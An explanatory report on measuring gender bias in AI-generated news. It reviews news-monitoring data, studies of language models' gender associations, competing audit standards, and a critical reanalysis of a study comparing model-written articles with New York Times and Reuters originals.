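# Gender bias in AI-generated news: how to measure it, what it does to readers, and how to correct it

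## Background: AI in the news and women in the news

Gender bias in AI-generated news is the tendency of news made by generative artificial intelligence to leave women out or stereotype them. AI-generated news covers text, summaries, headlines and pictures made wholly or partly by a generative model, whether a newspaper, a platform or a chat assistant publishes them. Most of the text comes from large language models (LLMs), programs that are trained on large amounts of text and write by predicting what comes next. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini run on such models. Journalists quoted far more men than women long before these programs existed, and the programs were trained partly on what those journalists wrote.

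The word "bias" covers two separate faults. The first, under-representation, means that women appear, speak or are cited less than they should be by some chosen standard, such as the original article or equal numbers. Suppose an article contains the sentence "Health minister Paul Berg and epidemiologist Anna Lind said the outbreak had passed its peak," and an AI summary turns it into "Health minister Paul Berg said the outbreak had passed its peak." The summary leaves Lind out, though nothing in it is unkind to her.

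Stereotyped portrayal means describing a person by traits or roles assumed from gender, such as looks or family, instead of by what makes them relevant to the story. Suppose a reporter writes "Anna Lind, who ran the vaccine trial, presented its results on Monday", and a model rewrites it as "Anna Lind, a mother of two with a warm smile, presented the results of the vaccine trial on Monday." The new version still names Lind but no longer says that she ran the trial. An editor who only counts names would notice if a woman were left out but would miss this change, so a newsroom that adds women to its copy can improve its count while its portrayals get worse.

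### The news that models learn from

The longest record of women in the news comes from the Global Media Monitoring Project (GMMP), in which volunteer teams code a single day's news every five years. *Who Makes the News?* (Macharia, Dueñas Guzmán and Molina, 2025) reports the results of the seventh round, which covered 6 May 2025. Teams in 94 countries (the methods annex gives 92) coded 30,049 stories from newspapers, radio, television and news websites, containing 58,563 people. For each person they recorded sex, occupation, function in the story, and whether the story presented the person as a victim. The project weights each country's data by population, number of outlets and circulation, so that countries with many newspapers do not dominate the results. A funding shortage reduced the number of participating countries by 19% from the previous round.

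In 2025, women were 26% of the people seen, heard or spoken about in print and broadcast news, up from 17% in 1995. Most of that rise came before 2010, when the share was 24%. On news websites, women were 29% (one of the summaries gives 28%), up from 25% in 2015. The share varies a good deal with the person's role in the story.

| Function in the story | Women, print and broadcast | Women, news websites |
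|---|---|---|
| Giving popular opinion | 45% | 40% |
| Speaking from personal experience | 42% | 39% |
| Eyewitness | 35% | 34% |
| Subject of the story | 24% | 29% |
| Spokesperson | 23% | 25% |
| Expert or commentator | 23% | 28% |

Women come closest to parity with men as members of the public giving their opinions. Their share of experts in online news has risen by seven percentage points in ten years. In print and broadcast news, women were 22% of the people in stories about politics, 25% in those about the economy and 15% in those about sport.

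Macharia and colleagues stress that only 3% of stories clearly challenged stereotypes, the same share as in 2005. The other 97% were not necessarily sexist, since they include neutral stories on subjects such as traffic, which offer few chances to challenge a stereotype. The counts of how journalists describe people are more informative. Print and broadcast stories identified 16% of women and 5% of men by family status, and presented 10% of women and 5% of men as victims. Newspapers gave the age of 37% of women and 31% of men. Among people whose only stated occupation was homemaker or parent, 73% were women.

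Some of this reflects the world that journalists report on, since most heads of government are men. But women were 25% of the legal professionals in the news, compared with 47% of lawyers in a 2024 International Bar Association study of 11 countries that Macharia and colleagues cite. The comparison is rough because the countries differ, but the gap is wide. The project's stronger claim, that real-world conditions don't account for 65–75% of gender inequality in the news, is based on comparing countries. National measures of gender attitudes and equality explain only about a third of the differences between countries' news scores, but that doesn't mean journalists cause the other two-thirds of the gap in any one country.

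The project did not measure AI. Some of the stories coded that day may well have been written by AI, but the standard questions did not cover this. Macharia and colleagues discuss AI mostly as a pressure on an already fragile news industry, though their recommendations also mention it as a possible tool for counting sources by gender.

For a model trained on news archives, the thirty-year record matters more than the latest figure of 26%, because the archives include articles from the years when women were 17%, 21% or 24% of the people in the news. The 26% figure does not measure the share of women in any training set. The GMMP samples radio and television as well as text, and developers mix news with books, forums and many other sources.

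### How a language model acquires gender associations

An LLM writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities. The probability of a token with score *z* is proportional to exp(*z*/*T*), where *T* is a setting called temperature. The program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

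The model learns the scores during training. In the first stage, pretraining, the developers run it through a very large body of text and adjust its internal numbers to raise the probability of whichever token came next. If the text continues "the surgeon said that" with "he" six times for every four times it continues with "she", a well-trained model will give the two pronouns probabilities in roughly the same 60-to-40 ratio, although the program contains no rule about surgeons.

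A low temperature setting can then increase the bias towards "he". At a temperature of 1, the model writes "he" in about 60% of such sentences, counting only "he" and "she", which is a ratio of 1.5 to 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.2 favours likely words and raises that ratio to its fifth power, about 7.6 to 1, so "he" appears about 88% of the time. Researchers call this amplification, meaning that the output departs further from the standard than the material behind it does.

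*How far can bias go?* (2024) looked for a link between training text and output in OLMo 7B, a model whose makers publish its training text. The proportions of women and men that the base model (the model straight after pretraining) gave to different occupations closely matched those in the training text, though across all occupations the model reduced women's share further. Jayathma Wickramanayake of UN Women says more generally in *AI is getting women wrong as gender bias persists, data reveals* (Carmo, 2026) that models "pull bias from decades of text written by people".

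The best-known early results are from UNESCO, the UN's cultural organisation, in March 2024. According to The Star's *International Women’s Day* (2024), a report from the news agency AFP, UNESCO's experts tested OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2. The models linked women's names with words such as "home", "family" and "children", and men's with "business", "salary" and "career". They described men as teachers, lawyers and doctors, and often described women as cooks, domestic servants or prostitutes. GPT-3.5 was the least biased of the three. All three models are long out of date, so an auditor should treat the study as history. Carmo repeats a figure that still circulates, that about one in five sentence completions were sexist or misogynistic. An auditor should treat that as history too, because it is given without a model or a date.

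*Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* (Kotek and Dockum, 2023) tested four models on sentences with an ambiguous pronoun, such as "The doctor phoned the nurse because she was late". The models were three to six times more likely to match the pronoun to the occupation that fitted the gender stereotype. Their choices followed people's perceptions of jobs more closely than official job statistics. The models also gave factually wrong explanations for their choices, so asking a model why it wrote "she" is a poor way to audit it.

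Before offering a base model to the public as a chat assistant, developers usually train it further, first on example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then on people's judgments of its answers (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF). In RLHF, people compare answers to the same request, and the training makes answers like the preferred ones more probable. If the judges mark down stories in which every engineer is a man, the model will write fewer of them.

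Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, asked ten models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, for the opening of a story about a person in a given occupation, 75 times for each of 106 occupations. Women led at least 80% of the stories in 35 occupations, and men did so in only five. Although the models seem to have shifted towards women overall, the ranking of occupations from most female to most male still matched people's stereotypes of those jobs better than it matched US employment figures.

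Chen and colleagues suspect fine-tuning and human feedback, and point to GPT-2 XL, which had neither and gave 82% of its stories a male lead. The comparison is at best weak evidence, since GPT-2 XL also differs from GPT-4o in size, age and training text.

*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) makes a cleaner comparison by following one model, the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, through its training. The model generated 9,600 short narratives about workers in 15 occupations from prompts that didn't state the worker's gender. After fine-tuning on example answers, the odds of a female character were 2.31 times those of the base model. They rose to 2.77 times the base model's odds after training on preferred and rejected answers, a close relative of RLHF, and to 3.14 times after a last stage that rewards answers a computer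 can check. An increase of 3.14 times in the odds would take an occupation from 50% women to about 76%. The margins of error for the three stages overlap heavily, so the increase from fine-tuning is well supported, but how much the preference stage added is unclear.

Occupation still mattered far more than training stage. Compared with artists, the odds of a female character were 8.21 times as high for secretaries and 0.006 times as high for carpenters. Gadhia and colleagues could not trace the shift to simple word counts, since the fine-tuning text had only 7.7% more female words than male ones and its mentions of the 15 occupations were mostly male. Before any further training, their base model, OLMo 3, already wrote more women than US employment figures would suggest in nearly all of the 84 occupations from which they drew their 15. This complicates the view that raw models lean male and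 later training corrects them.

When the prompt stated the gender, the base model's stories about women were slightly more varied in content than its stories about men. Each later stage made the stories about men more varied, by 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations. For women, the gain was 0.27 after fine-tuning and statistically indistinguishable from zero after the two later stages. The finished model's stories about women were therefore less varied than its stories about men, even though it wrote about women more often when the prompt left the gender open.

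The direction of the bias also depends on what a researcher counts. *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes* (2025) measured the share of male and female cues across whole stories and found that every model leaned male, by 0.61 to 0.39 on average. GPT-4o mini had the strongest male lean, at 0.65, but it is also one of the ten models in which Chen and colleagues found too many women when they looked at the name of a lead character with a stated job.

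All of these results come from fiction or test sentences. News gives a model less freedom, because the facts determine who the minister is and whether the minister is a woman. But the model can still vary in which people it keeps from the source, how it describes them, and how it handles people whose gender the source does not give.

### Where AI enters the news, and how much of it people meet

Macharia and colleagues note that newsrooms use generative AI for research, transcription, headlines and story-writing, and that publishers use it to personalise news, write summaries and combine several sources into one item. Each use can introduce bias in a different way. A model that drafts an article from notes, or rewrites a press release, chooses the adjectives. A summary leaves out some of the people in a story, and a headline has room for only one or two. Translating "the doctor" from English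 into Spanish requires a choice between *el doctor* and *la doctora*, even when the English text doesn't give the doctor's gender. An image generator given the prompt "a surgeon at work" has to give the surgeon a particular appearance. A chat assistant answering a question about the news selects which outlets and experts the user hears about.

The best count of AI text in newspapers comes from *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025), which covers 186,507 articles that 1,528 US newspapers published online between mid-June and mid-September 2025. Pangram, a commercial program that labels text as human-written, AI-generated or mixed, labelled 5.2% of the articles AI-generated and 3.9% mixed, for a total of 9.1%.

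The reliability of that number depends on the detector, and some of the researchers work for the company that sells it. Pangram reports a false alarm rate of 0.001% on news, while an outside study found 0.08%. Even at the higher rate, about 150 of the 186,507 articles would be false alarms, against some 17,000 that the detector flagged. Russell and colleagues also ran it on 5,029 opinion pieces from before December 2022, when hardly anyone could have used ChatGPT, and it flagged five. The "mixed" label is a bigger concern than false alarms, because it covers both reporters who had a paragraph polished and reporters who had half the story written.

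AI use varied widely around the 9.1% average. The share was 1.7% at newspapers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. The gap narrows to 5.0% against 8.5% if each newspaper counts equally, regardless of how many articles it published. Weather stories had the highest share, while crime stories (5.2%) and war stories (4.3%) were well below the average.

The share of articles the detector flagged varied most by language, from 8.0% of those in English to 31.0% of those in other languages. About four-fifths of the flagged non-English articles were in Spanish. To check whether machine translation of human-written articles could have fooled the detector, the researchers translated 300 English articles into 12 languages. Translation usually lowered the AI score, so that explanation is unlikely, but they still call the finding exploratory. It is relevant to gender bias because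 Spanish marks gender on nouns and adjectives that English leaves neutral.

Readers could seldom tell when a newspaper had used AI. In a sample of 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, seven disclosed the use of AI, and 186 of the 200 newspapers had no public policy on it. Editors had not always checked the text either. The researchers found at least one fabricated or false claim in 41 of 100 articles labelled AI-generated, compared with five of 100 labelled human-written. The errors included invented quotations, for which no reporter had chosen the speaker. The audit covered authorship, so it does not show whether the flagged articles included fewer women than the others. It is also more than a year old. AI use was rising at the time, at least on the opinion pages of three national newspapers, where the flagged share went from 0.1% in 2022 to 3.4% in 2025.

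People also get news from AI chatbots. For its annual *Digital News Report*, the Reuters Institute (2026), a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford, had the polling firm YouGov survey almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. The share who use a chatbot for news each week rose from 7% to 10% in a year, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), but only 1% call it their main source. Use for news ranges from 17% in the youngest age group to 5% in the oldest. These figures cover standalone chatbots such as ChatGPT and exclude people who only see AI summaries at the top of search pages, so the total audience for AI-written news is larger.

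Among people who use chatbots for news, the most common use is asking follow-up questions (42%), followed by getting the latest news (35%) and summarising it (34%). A third ask the chatbot whether a news source is reliable. Trust in chatbots for news is low in the population as a whole, at 20%, but higher among users, at 44%.

In the 27 markets where the Reuters Institute asked, 9% of people used chatbots for news, and 4% said they always or often clicked through to the original source. People tend to describe their own habits favorably, but even if these answers are accurate, more than half of the people who use chatbots for news do not regularly open the article and would have no way of noticing that the epidemiologist had been left out.

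## Deciding what counts as bias

To judge whether an AI summary that quotes three men and one woman is biased, an editor needs a standard to compare it against. The four main candidates are the article that a human wrote, the people who took part in the event, equal numbers of women and men, and the same text with only the gender changed. These standards can lead to different verdicts on the same summary.

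### One council meeting, four standards

Suppose ten people speak at a council meeting, three of them women. A reporter's article quotes five of the speakers, one of them a woman. A model then rewrites the article for the newspaper's app and quotes four people, including the same woman, so women are 25% of the people quoted in the rewrite.

| Standard | Women's share under the standard | The rewrite, at 25% |
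|---|---|---|
| Human original | 20% | 5 points above |
| The event | 30% | 5 points below |
| Equal numbers | 50% | 25 points below |
| Equal treatment when only gender changes | No set share | Unknown until someone swaps the genders and runs the model again |

The rewrite does not amplify the under-representation of women. The reporter's article fell 10 points short of the women's share at the meeting, and the rewrite falls 5 points short. Measured against equal numbers of women and men, the shortfall shrank from 30 points to 25. But women are still under-represented by both standards, and an auditor who looked only for amplification would pass a story that leaves out two of the three women who spoke.

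The improvement isn't much evidence in the model's favor either. The model cut one person from a group of four men and one woman. Cutting someone at random would remove a man four times in five, leaving 25% women, and the woman one time in five, leaving none. The average is 20%, the same share as in the original. The reporter's choice is just as hard to judge from one article, since picking five of the ten speakers at random would produce one woman or none half the time. But if 100 such articles averaged one woman each, when random picks would average 1.5, chance would be very unlikely to explain the difference.

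Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization* that the wrong average can hide a steady tilt, even across many stories. If one model puts women's share 10 points too low in every summary, and another puts it 10 points too low in half of them and 10 points too high in the rest, the average unsigned difference (the size of the error, ignoring direction) is 10 points for both. The average signed difference, which keeps the direction, is minus 10 for the first and zero for the second. An auditor needs both numbers, because a signed average of zero can hide many individual stories that treat someone unfairly. Li and colleagues tested thirteen LLMs for political leaning, stance and sentiment, not gender, and found that most of them over-represented some viewpoints.

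### When each standard works and when it misleads

The human original is usually the easiest standard to apply because the publisher already has it. It also isolates what the model changed, which is why researchers have compared AI-written articles with New York Times and Reuters originals. But using it means accepting the reporter's choices as correct. If the reporter quoted no women, a rewrite that quoted none would still meet the standard.

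Comparing the output with the event avoids that problem, but someone has to find the minutes or a recording and decide who took part, including whether to count the 40 people who sat in the audience and said nothing. Strict proportion can also produce a bad summary. Li and colleagues describe hotel reviews where most of the positive ones repeat the same two points, while the negative ones raise four different points. A summary in proportion to the number of reviews would repeat itself. Similarly, if all seven men at the council meeting complained about parking and the three women raised three separate issues, a good summary might well give the women more than 30% of the space.

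*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) is the closest real case to the council meeting. It tested how five LLMs summarised debates in the European Parliament. The models systematically left out speeches from the middle of a debate, represented speakers of languages other than English less faithfully, and gave better results for left-of-centre parties. The study tested speaking order, language and party, but not gender. Speaking order alone could still produce a gender gap, because if the chair of a meeting tends to call on women in the middle, the model will leave out more women even if it doesn't respond to their gender.

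A gender-swap test would miss that gap. The tester changes only "Councillor Maria Holt" to "Councillor Mark Holt" and compares the model's output over repeated runs. If the results differ by more than the model's ordinary randomness, gender caused the difference. This is the clearest evidence of cause, and nobody has to decide what share of women is right. But a model that drops everyone in the middle of the meeting would pass, because it would drop Mark as readily as Maria. The test also doesn't work when gender is part of the story, as in a report on the first woman to lead the council.

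Equal numbers is the simplest standard to explain, but also the easiest to misuse. A report on a men's football match should not be half about women, because all the players are men. In the 2025 monitoring by Macharia and colleagues, women were 11% of the people in print and broadcast stories about team sports. Reporters can't change some of the reasons for that figure, such as who played, but they can choose which matches to cover and which analyst to call afterwards.

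The BBC's 50:50 Project, which aims for equal numbers of women and men among contributors, counts only people whom journalists can choose. Its founder, Ros Atkins, told the journalism institute Poynter (2018) that he counted the experts his programme chose and left out the politicians, spokespeople and eyewitnesses who make the news. FIPP's *The BBC 5050 Project* gives the prime minister as an example of someone the teams do not count. The project's team, writing for the publishers' association Digital Content Next, calls this principle "control", meaning a journalist's ability to choose who appears.

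The same rule works well for AI. A model that summarises a council meeting has no control over who spoke, so the meeting itself is the fairer standard. A chat assistant that suggests five economists for an interview can choose almost freely, so equal numbers of women and men is a reasonable target.

### What an auditor can count

Choosing what to report, including which meetings to attend and whom to phone, is separate from choosing how to report it, including the wording, the order and the prominence given to each person. Tests of generated text mostly examine how the news is reported, because the tester usually gives the model its facts. They can show which people in the source the model left out, but not whom the reporter never called. When a chat assistant picks the day's stories itself, an auditor can examine those choices too.

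In *Women who break the glass ceiling get a “paper cut”*, Shor, van de Rijt and Kulkarni (2022) used computer-scored sentiment for 14 million names in 1,323 newspapers, and proposed that women's coverage becomes more negative as they become more famous. An auditor should therefore measure the tone of women's coverage as well as the amount.

| What to count | What the count can miss |
|---|---|
| People named | Whether they get to speak |
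| People quoted | How long or prominent each quote is |
| People in expert roles | Women with expertise who appear only as "residents" |
| Pronouns ("she", "he") | People whom the story mentions only by name |
| Mentions of looks or family | Whether the detail matters to the story |
| Words of agency and of warmth | Sentences that convey either one in other words |

Counts of who is named and who is quoted can differ widely. *Gender Stereotypes Make Women Invisible* (2026) examined 408 media texts with women scientists in their headlines, many of them from 2016 and 2017, and found that 18.87% mentioned the scientist without quoting her. Macharia and colleagues monitored wider news coverage on websites, where 46% of the women and 45% of the men who appeared were directly quoted, so the gender gap was in who appeared at all. Photographs are a poor measure of standing because newspapers pictured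 a larger share of the women in their stories (31%) than of the men (23%), but tended to show men's faces and women's whole bodies.

Any of these counts needs to compare similar stories. *Structural Under-Representation of Women in News* (2026) calculates women's share of quotes in the Gender Gap Tracker, a collection of about 3.5 million Canadian news articles published since October 2018. It also labels each article's topic and the country it is about, because that share varies with both. Without such labels, an AI service that carries more football stories than its rivals could look more biased than it is.

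Words of agency and warmth are the hardest to count. Agentic language presents people as leading, deciding and starting things, while communal language presents them as helping, caring and maintaining relationships. In *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?*, Wan and Chang (2024) subtract the percentage of communal sentences in a text from the percentage of agentic ones, and compare the average score for men with the average for women. If texts about men are 70% agentic and 30% communal, they score 40. If texts about women are 60% agentic and 40% communal, they score 20, and the gender gap is 20 points.

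Lists of agentic and communal words are an obvious but unreliable way to tell which kind of language a sentence uses. Wan and Chang found that word lists classified only 46.65% of test sentences correctly, against 91.69% for a classifier they trained. The classifier would probably be less accurate on news, because GPT-3.5 wrote the test sentences to be one kind or the other and the researchers removed the ambiguous ones.

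Using the trained classifier, the researchers found more agentic language about men than about women in biographies, professor reviews and reference letters written by GPT-3.5, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and none of the texts were news. The study's main bias score is also unsigned, so a model that favoured women by the same amount would get the same score. Communal language may be appropriate in some stories, such as one about a hospice nurse, so the fair comparison is between women and men in the same job.

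### How the definition changes the verdict

Many auditors will want to skip the counting and ask a person or an LLM whether an article is biased. An August 2026 study shows how much the answer depends on the definition they supply. Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, had 354 people in the US each rate six news articles, from a pool of 300, for four kinds of bias. For gender bias, each person received one of three definitions at random, in a short or a long version:

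- **Visibility:** the article quotes one gender more, treats it as expert more often or puts it at the centre of the story.
- **Stereotyped traits:** the article assumes that one gender is naturally caring, emotional, tough or suited to lead.
- **Irrelevant personal focus:** the article dwells on looks, family or likeability in a way that it probably wouldn't for another gender in the same role.

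The visibility definition corresponds to under-representation, and the other two are forms of stereotyped portrayal. People rated articles on a scale from 1 to 6, where 6 meant strong agreement that the article contained gender bias. The average rating was 2.33 under the visibility definition, 2.02 under stereotyped traits and 2.03 under personal focus. The difference is small but very unlikely to be due to chance. Adding more explanation and examples to the definitions did not significantly change the gender ratings.

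The choice of definition affected most of the LLMs' scores more than people's. The largest gap between two gender definitions was about a third of a point for people, compared with 0.96 points for GPT-4o, 0.80 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.59 for Qwen2.5-7B. Llama 3.1 8B had a gap of only 0.06, but this doesn't show that it was reliable, because it gave almost every article the lowest score for gender bias whatever the definition.

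People who had the same definition also disagreed about individual articles. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, they scored 0.11 for gender bias and 0.56 for political bias. The margin of error for the gender score includes zero. The ratings can therefore show that one definition leads to more findings of bias than another across hundreds of articles, but they are weak evidence that any single article is sexist. A second LLM is not much of a check, since GPT-4o and Claude agreed with each other far more than LLMs agreed with people.

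Wessel and colleagues recommend measuring bias under at least two distinct definitions and reporting how much the results vary. A rater using the visibility definition might flag the council story, while raters using the other two would probably find nothing. But the visibility definition does not specify what share of women to expect, and a detector given only the article cannot determine that three women spoke at the meeting, so someone still has to supply the standard.

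### Should news mirror the world or correct it?

The choice of standard reflects an older argument about what news is for. One side holds that news should mirror the world, so if most ministers are men, most ministers in the news will be too. The other holds that news helps keep the world unequal and should work against that inequality. In the foreword to the report by Macharia and colleagues, Kirsi Madi of UN Women recalls that governments agreed in 1995 that the media can drive change as well as reflect society.

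The best evidence that news coverage mirrors society comes from *A Paper Ceiling* (2015), in which Shor, van de Rijt and colleagues analysed names in 13 US newspapers from 1983 to 2008 and in about 2,000 news sources from 2004 to 2009. They concluded that inequality in society was the main cause of the gap in coverage between men and women, because newspapers concentrate on people at the very top of politics, business and sport, and most of those people were men. Replacing a male editor with a female one made no noticeable difference. This finding explains the gap but doesn't settle whether it is acceptable, since concentrating on people at the top is itself an editorial choice.

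Two of the same researchers, Shor and van de Rijt, and a new co-author, Fotouhi, later argued in *A Large-Scale Test of Gender Bias in the Media* (2019) that unequal coverage does not prove bias unless it remains after allowing for people's positions and the public's interest in them. They paired 10,470 notable women with men of similar age in the same field, using news from 2004 to 2009. The typical woman had 301 mentions a year and the typical man 385. When they also matched the pairs on Wikipedia page views, as a measure of public interest, the figures were 300 and 826. The gap widened because the women attracted more page views than the men in the first comparison, so matching on page views paired them with more famous men.

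In some fields, comparing people who attracted similar public interest reversed the result. Female basketball players had half the coverage of male players of similar age, but about 4.5 times the coverage of men who attracted equally little public interest. An editor could cite the first figure as proof of bias against women and the second as proof of bias in their favor. Public interest is not a neutral standard, because people look up players they have read about. Shor and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that it makes their overall estimate of bias against women too low.

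Anyone who wants AI-generated news to mirror existing gender patterns also has to choose between the patterns people see around them and those in their media. Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, surveyed 695 people in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the US about who usually does each of 22 jobs and household tasks. When they asked eight LLMs, including GPT-5.1, the same questions, the answers broadly matched local views. But when they asked the models to write scripts and other media about someone doing those tasks, the results shifted towards men by 0.72 points on a scale from −2 to +2, bringing them close to the male share in film and television. The shift was significant in Hindi, Swahili and Yoruba, but much smaller and not significant when the researchers asked in English about the three countries outside the US. The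 test covered entertainment, so the size of the shift may not carry over to news.

An auditor can often act without settling the argument. Women were 30% of the speakers at the council meeting but 25% of the people in the rewrite. If a shortfall like that persists over many meetings, the coverage is biased even by the standard that news should only reflect what happened. The two sides disagree when the model has a free choice, such as which economist to suggest. For those cases, a publisher has to choose a standard and state it before the audit begins. Otherwise it will be able to pick whichever standard makes its results look best.

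## Comparing generated articles with human originals

An auditor who uses human originals as the standard needs pairs of articles on the same story, one by a journalist and one by a model. *Bias of AI-generated content* (Fang, Che and colleagues, 2024) compared 8,629 human articles with versions written by each of seven models and concluded that all seven models discriminated against women. *Do LLMs have a Gender (Entropy) Bias?* (2025) repeats this conclusion as "notable discrimination against females". The 2024 study's word counts clearly support it for only one model, a news-writing program from 2019. The other six, including ChatGPT, often departed from the originals' balance of female and male words, but by about as much toward female words as toward male words.

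### How the headline test worked

The originals were 4,860 New York Times articles from December 2022 to April 2023 and 3,769 Reuters articles from April 2023. Fang and colleagues chose the two outlets for their reputation for accurate and unbiased reporting, and chose recent articles to avoid text the models had been trained on. They rejected equal mentions of men and women as a standard because some news, such as the men's World Cup final, is mostly about one gender.

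Each model received only the original article's headline. For the 2022 World Cup final, the researchers asked for a news article with the title "Argentina Wins the 2022 World Cup, Defeating France". They then compared the words, sentence tone and topics of the generated article with those of the original.

The word comparison uses a list of 20 female words and 20 male ones. It includes pronouns ("she", "his"), family words ("daughter", "uncle") and general words ("women", "boy"). For each article, the researchers calculated the female share of these words, and the score for a pair is the difference between the two shares, ignoring its direction:

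*female share* = female words ÷ (female words + male words)

*score* = | female share of the generated article − female share of the original |

If the original has six female words and four male ones, its female share is 60%. A generated article with a share of 40% or 80% scores 0.2. The paper calls this score a Wasserstein distance, a general measure of how far apart two distributions are, but with only two groups it is just the difference between the two female shares. A model's overall score is the average over all its pairs.

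The list of gendered words leaves out names, as well as "wife", "husband", "Ms" and "spokeswoman". The sentence "Epidemiologist Anna Lind said the outbreak had passed its peak" therefore counts as mentioning nobody of either gender. The researchers dropped any pair in which either article had no listed words, which left 3,594 of the 8,629 pairs for ChatGPT. The results therefore miss one of the worst possible outcomes, in which a model removes the only woman from a story and adds no other gendered words.

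| Model and release year | Average length (originals: 675 words) | Score | Articles with a lower female share, where the original had female words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grover (2019) | 575 | 0.24 | 74% |
| GPT-2 (2019) | 373 | 0.32 | 69% |
| GPT-3 curie (2020) | 209 | 0.19 | 56% |
| GPT-3 davinci (2020) | 254 | 0.17 | 56% |
| ChatGPT (2022) | 292 | 0.15 | 57% |
| Cohere (2022) | 505 | 0.20 | 59% |
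| LLaMA-7B (2023) | 208 | 0.23 | 62% |

ChatGPT had the best score, at 0.15, meaning the female share in its articles differed from the original by an average of 15 percentage points. Where the original contained female words, 57% of ChatGPT's articles had a lower female share, and the average drop in those articles was 24.5 points. The paper's claim that the models discriminate against women in their choice of words relies on these last two figures and their equivalents for the other models.

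Fang and colleagues credit human-feedback training (RLHF) for ChatGPT's low score, because they list GPT-3 davinci as the same size and design but without that training. The two scores are close (0.154 for ChatGPT and 0.169 for davinci), and their margins of error overlap slightly. ChatGPT did no better than davinci on the share of articles that lost female words. A model that is better at guessing a story's subject would also score lower, even if it were no less biased.

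### How a model with no bias can score badly

Suppose original articles have a female share of 0%, 50% or 100%, equally often, and a model ignores the headline and picks one of the same three shares at random. The model has no tendency to add or remove women. The table gives the change in female share, in percentage points, for the nine equally likely combinations.

| Original | Model writes 0% | Model writes 50% | Model writes 100% |
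|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | +50 | +100 |
| 50% | −50 | 0 | +50 |
| 100% | −100 | −50 | 0 |

The increases and decreases cancel out, so the average signed difference is zero. Without the signs, the nine differences add up to 400 points and average 44, so the model scores 0.44, worse than any of the seven real models, although it treats women and men identically.

The proportion of articles that lose female words is just as misleading. Among originals that contain female words (the bottom two rows), half of the outputs have a lower female share, a third have the same share and a sixth have a higher one. The apparent strong tendency to remove women comes entirely from leaving out the top row, where the female share can only stay the same or rise. This is an example of regression to the mean, in which cases chosen because they start high fall on average even when nothing is pushing them down.

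ChatGPT uses the headline, so its articles should resemble the originals more than this model's do. But the same selection affects ChatGPT's results. Of the 3,594 originals in its usable pairs, 1,549 contained male words but no female ones, and the 57% figure excludes all of them.

### Which way the words moved

Neither the paper nor its appendix gives a signed difference for gender, but the published numbers imply that the female share was about 0.4 points lower on average in ChatGPT's articles than in the human originals. The 3,594 pairs differed by an average of 15.36 points in either direction, or about 55,200 points in total. The female share fell in 1,158 articles by an average of 24.50 points, or about 28,400 in total, so increases make up the other 26,800. This leaves a net decrease of roughly 1,500 points across all the pairs.

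Going by the published margins of error, this estimate is accurate to about one point either way, so ChatGPT's articles had no clear tilt towards men or women. The same calculation works for the other models. Fang and colleagues did publish signed figures for race, which are useful for comparison.

| Model | Change in female share of gendered words (calculated) | Change in Black share of race-related words (published) |
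|---|---|---|
| Grover | −7.3 points | −11.7 points |
| GPT-2 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| GPT-3 curie | +1.2 | −4.1 |
| GPT-3 davinci | −0.7 | −2.3 |
| ChatGPT | −0.4 | −1.9 |
| Cohere | −0.4 | −2.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | −0.4 | −2.8 |

Grover, a model built to write news, reduced the female share of gendered words. The change was small for the other six models, and only GPT-3 curie's, an increase, was borderline statistically significant.

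The race results are different, because all seven models reduced the share of words related to Black people by a statistically significant amount. They also show that an unsigned score can be much larger than the change in word share. ChatGPT's score for race was 0.23, or 23 points, while its share of Black-related words fell by 1.9 points. The race count was also more thorough than the gender count, because the researchers looked up the race of people named in the articles and added 27,453 names to the race-related words. They did not add names to the gender list.

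ChatGPT's articles can be biased even when the signed average is near zero. If it added women to stories about art and removed them from stories about politics, the two changes would cancel out in the average but make the coverage more stereotyped. The Times articles included 903 on the arts, 900 on politics and 933 on sport, so the researchers could have reported the signed difference for each subject, but they did not. An auditor who repeats the test should report these differences.

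### Tone and topics

For the second comparison, Fang and colleagues labelled each sentence as female or male, depending on which gender's words were more common in it. A program called TextBlob then rated the sentence's tone from −1 (most negative) to 1 (most positive). The labels are crude. For example, a sentence about a book that exposed a male novelist's harsh treatment of women counted as male because it had three male words and one female word.

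ChatGPT's sentences about women were more negative than the original's in 39.5% of the articles that the researchers could compare, and at least as positive in the rest. GPT-2 was the only model that made the tone more negative in more than half of its articles (51.3%). The researchers still present the results as bias against women, because ChatGPT's tone fell by an average of 0.13 in the articles where it became more negative. But that average excludes the articles where the tone became more positive, and it doesn't show whether sentences about men became more negative by the same amount.

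On a separate measure of rude or abusive language, sentences about women scored worse than those in the human originals in 29% of ChatGPT's articles and 60% of GPT-2's. Where ChatGPT scored worse, the average increase was small, about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

For the third comparison, software sorted the text into 250 topics by finding words that tend to appear together. A topic counted as female if sentences with mostly female words appeared in it much more often than chance would predict. One female topic combined art and family, with words such as "gallery", "painting", "husband" and "daughter". A male topic covered US elections, with words such as "Trump", "candidate" and "governor".

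ChatGPT gave female topics a smaller share than the original did in 26% of articles. This is much lower than the 57% for words, partly because it includes all the pairs, even those where the original had no female topics and the share could not fall. The signed difference, calculated as before, is a rise of about 11 points in ChatGPT's share of female topics. Four other models also show rises, while Grover and GPT-2 show falls of about 5 and 7 points.

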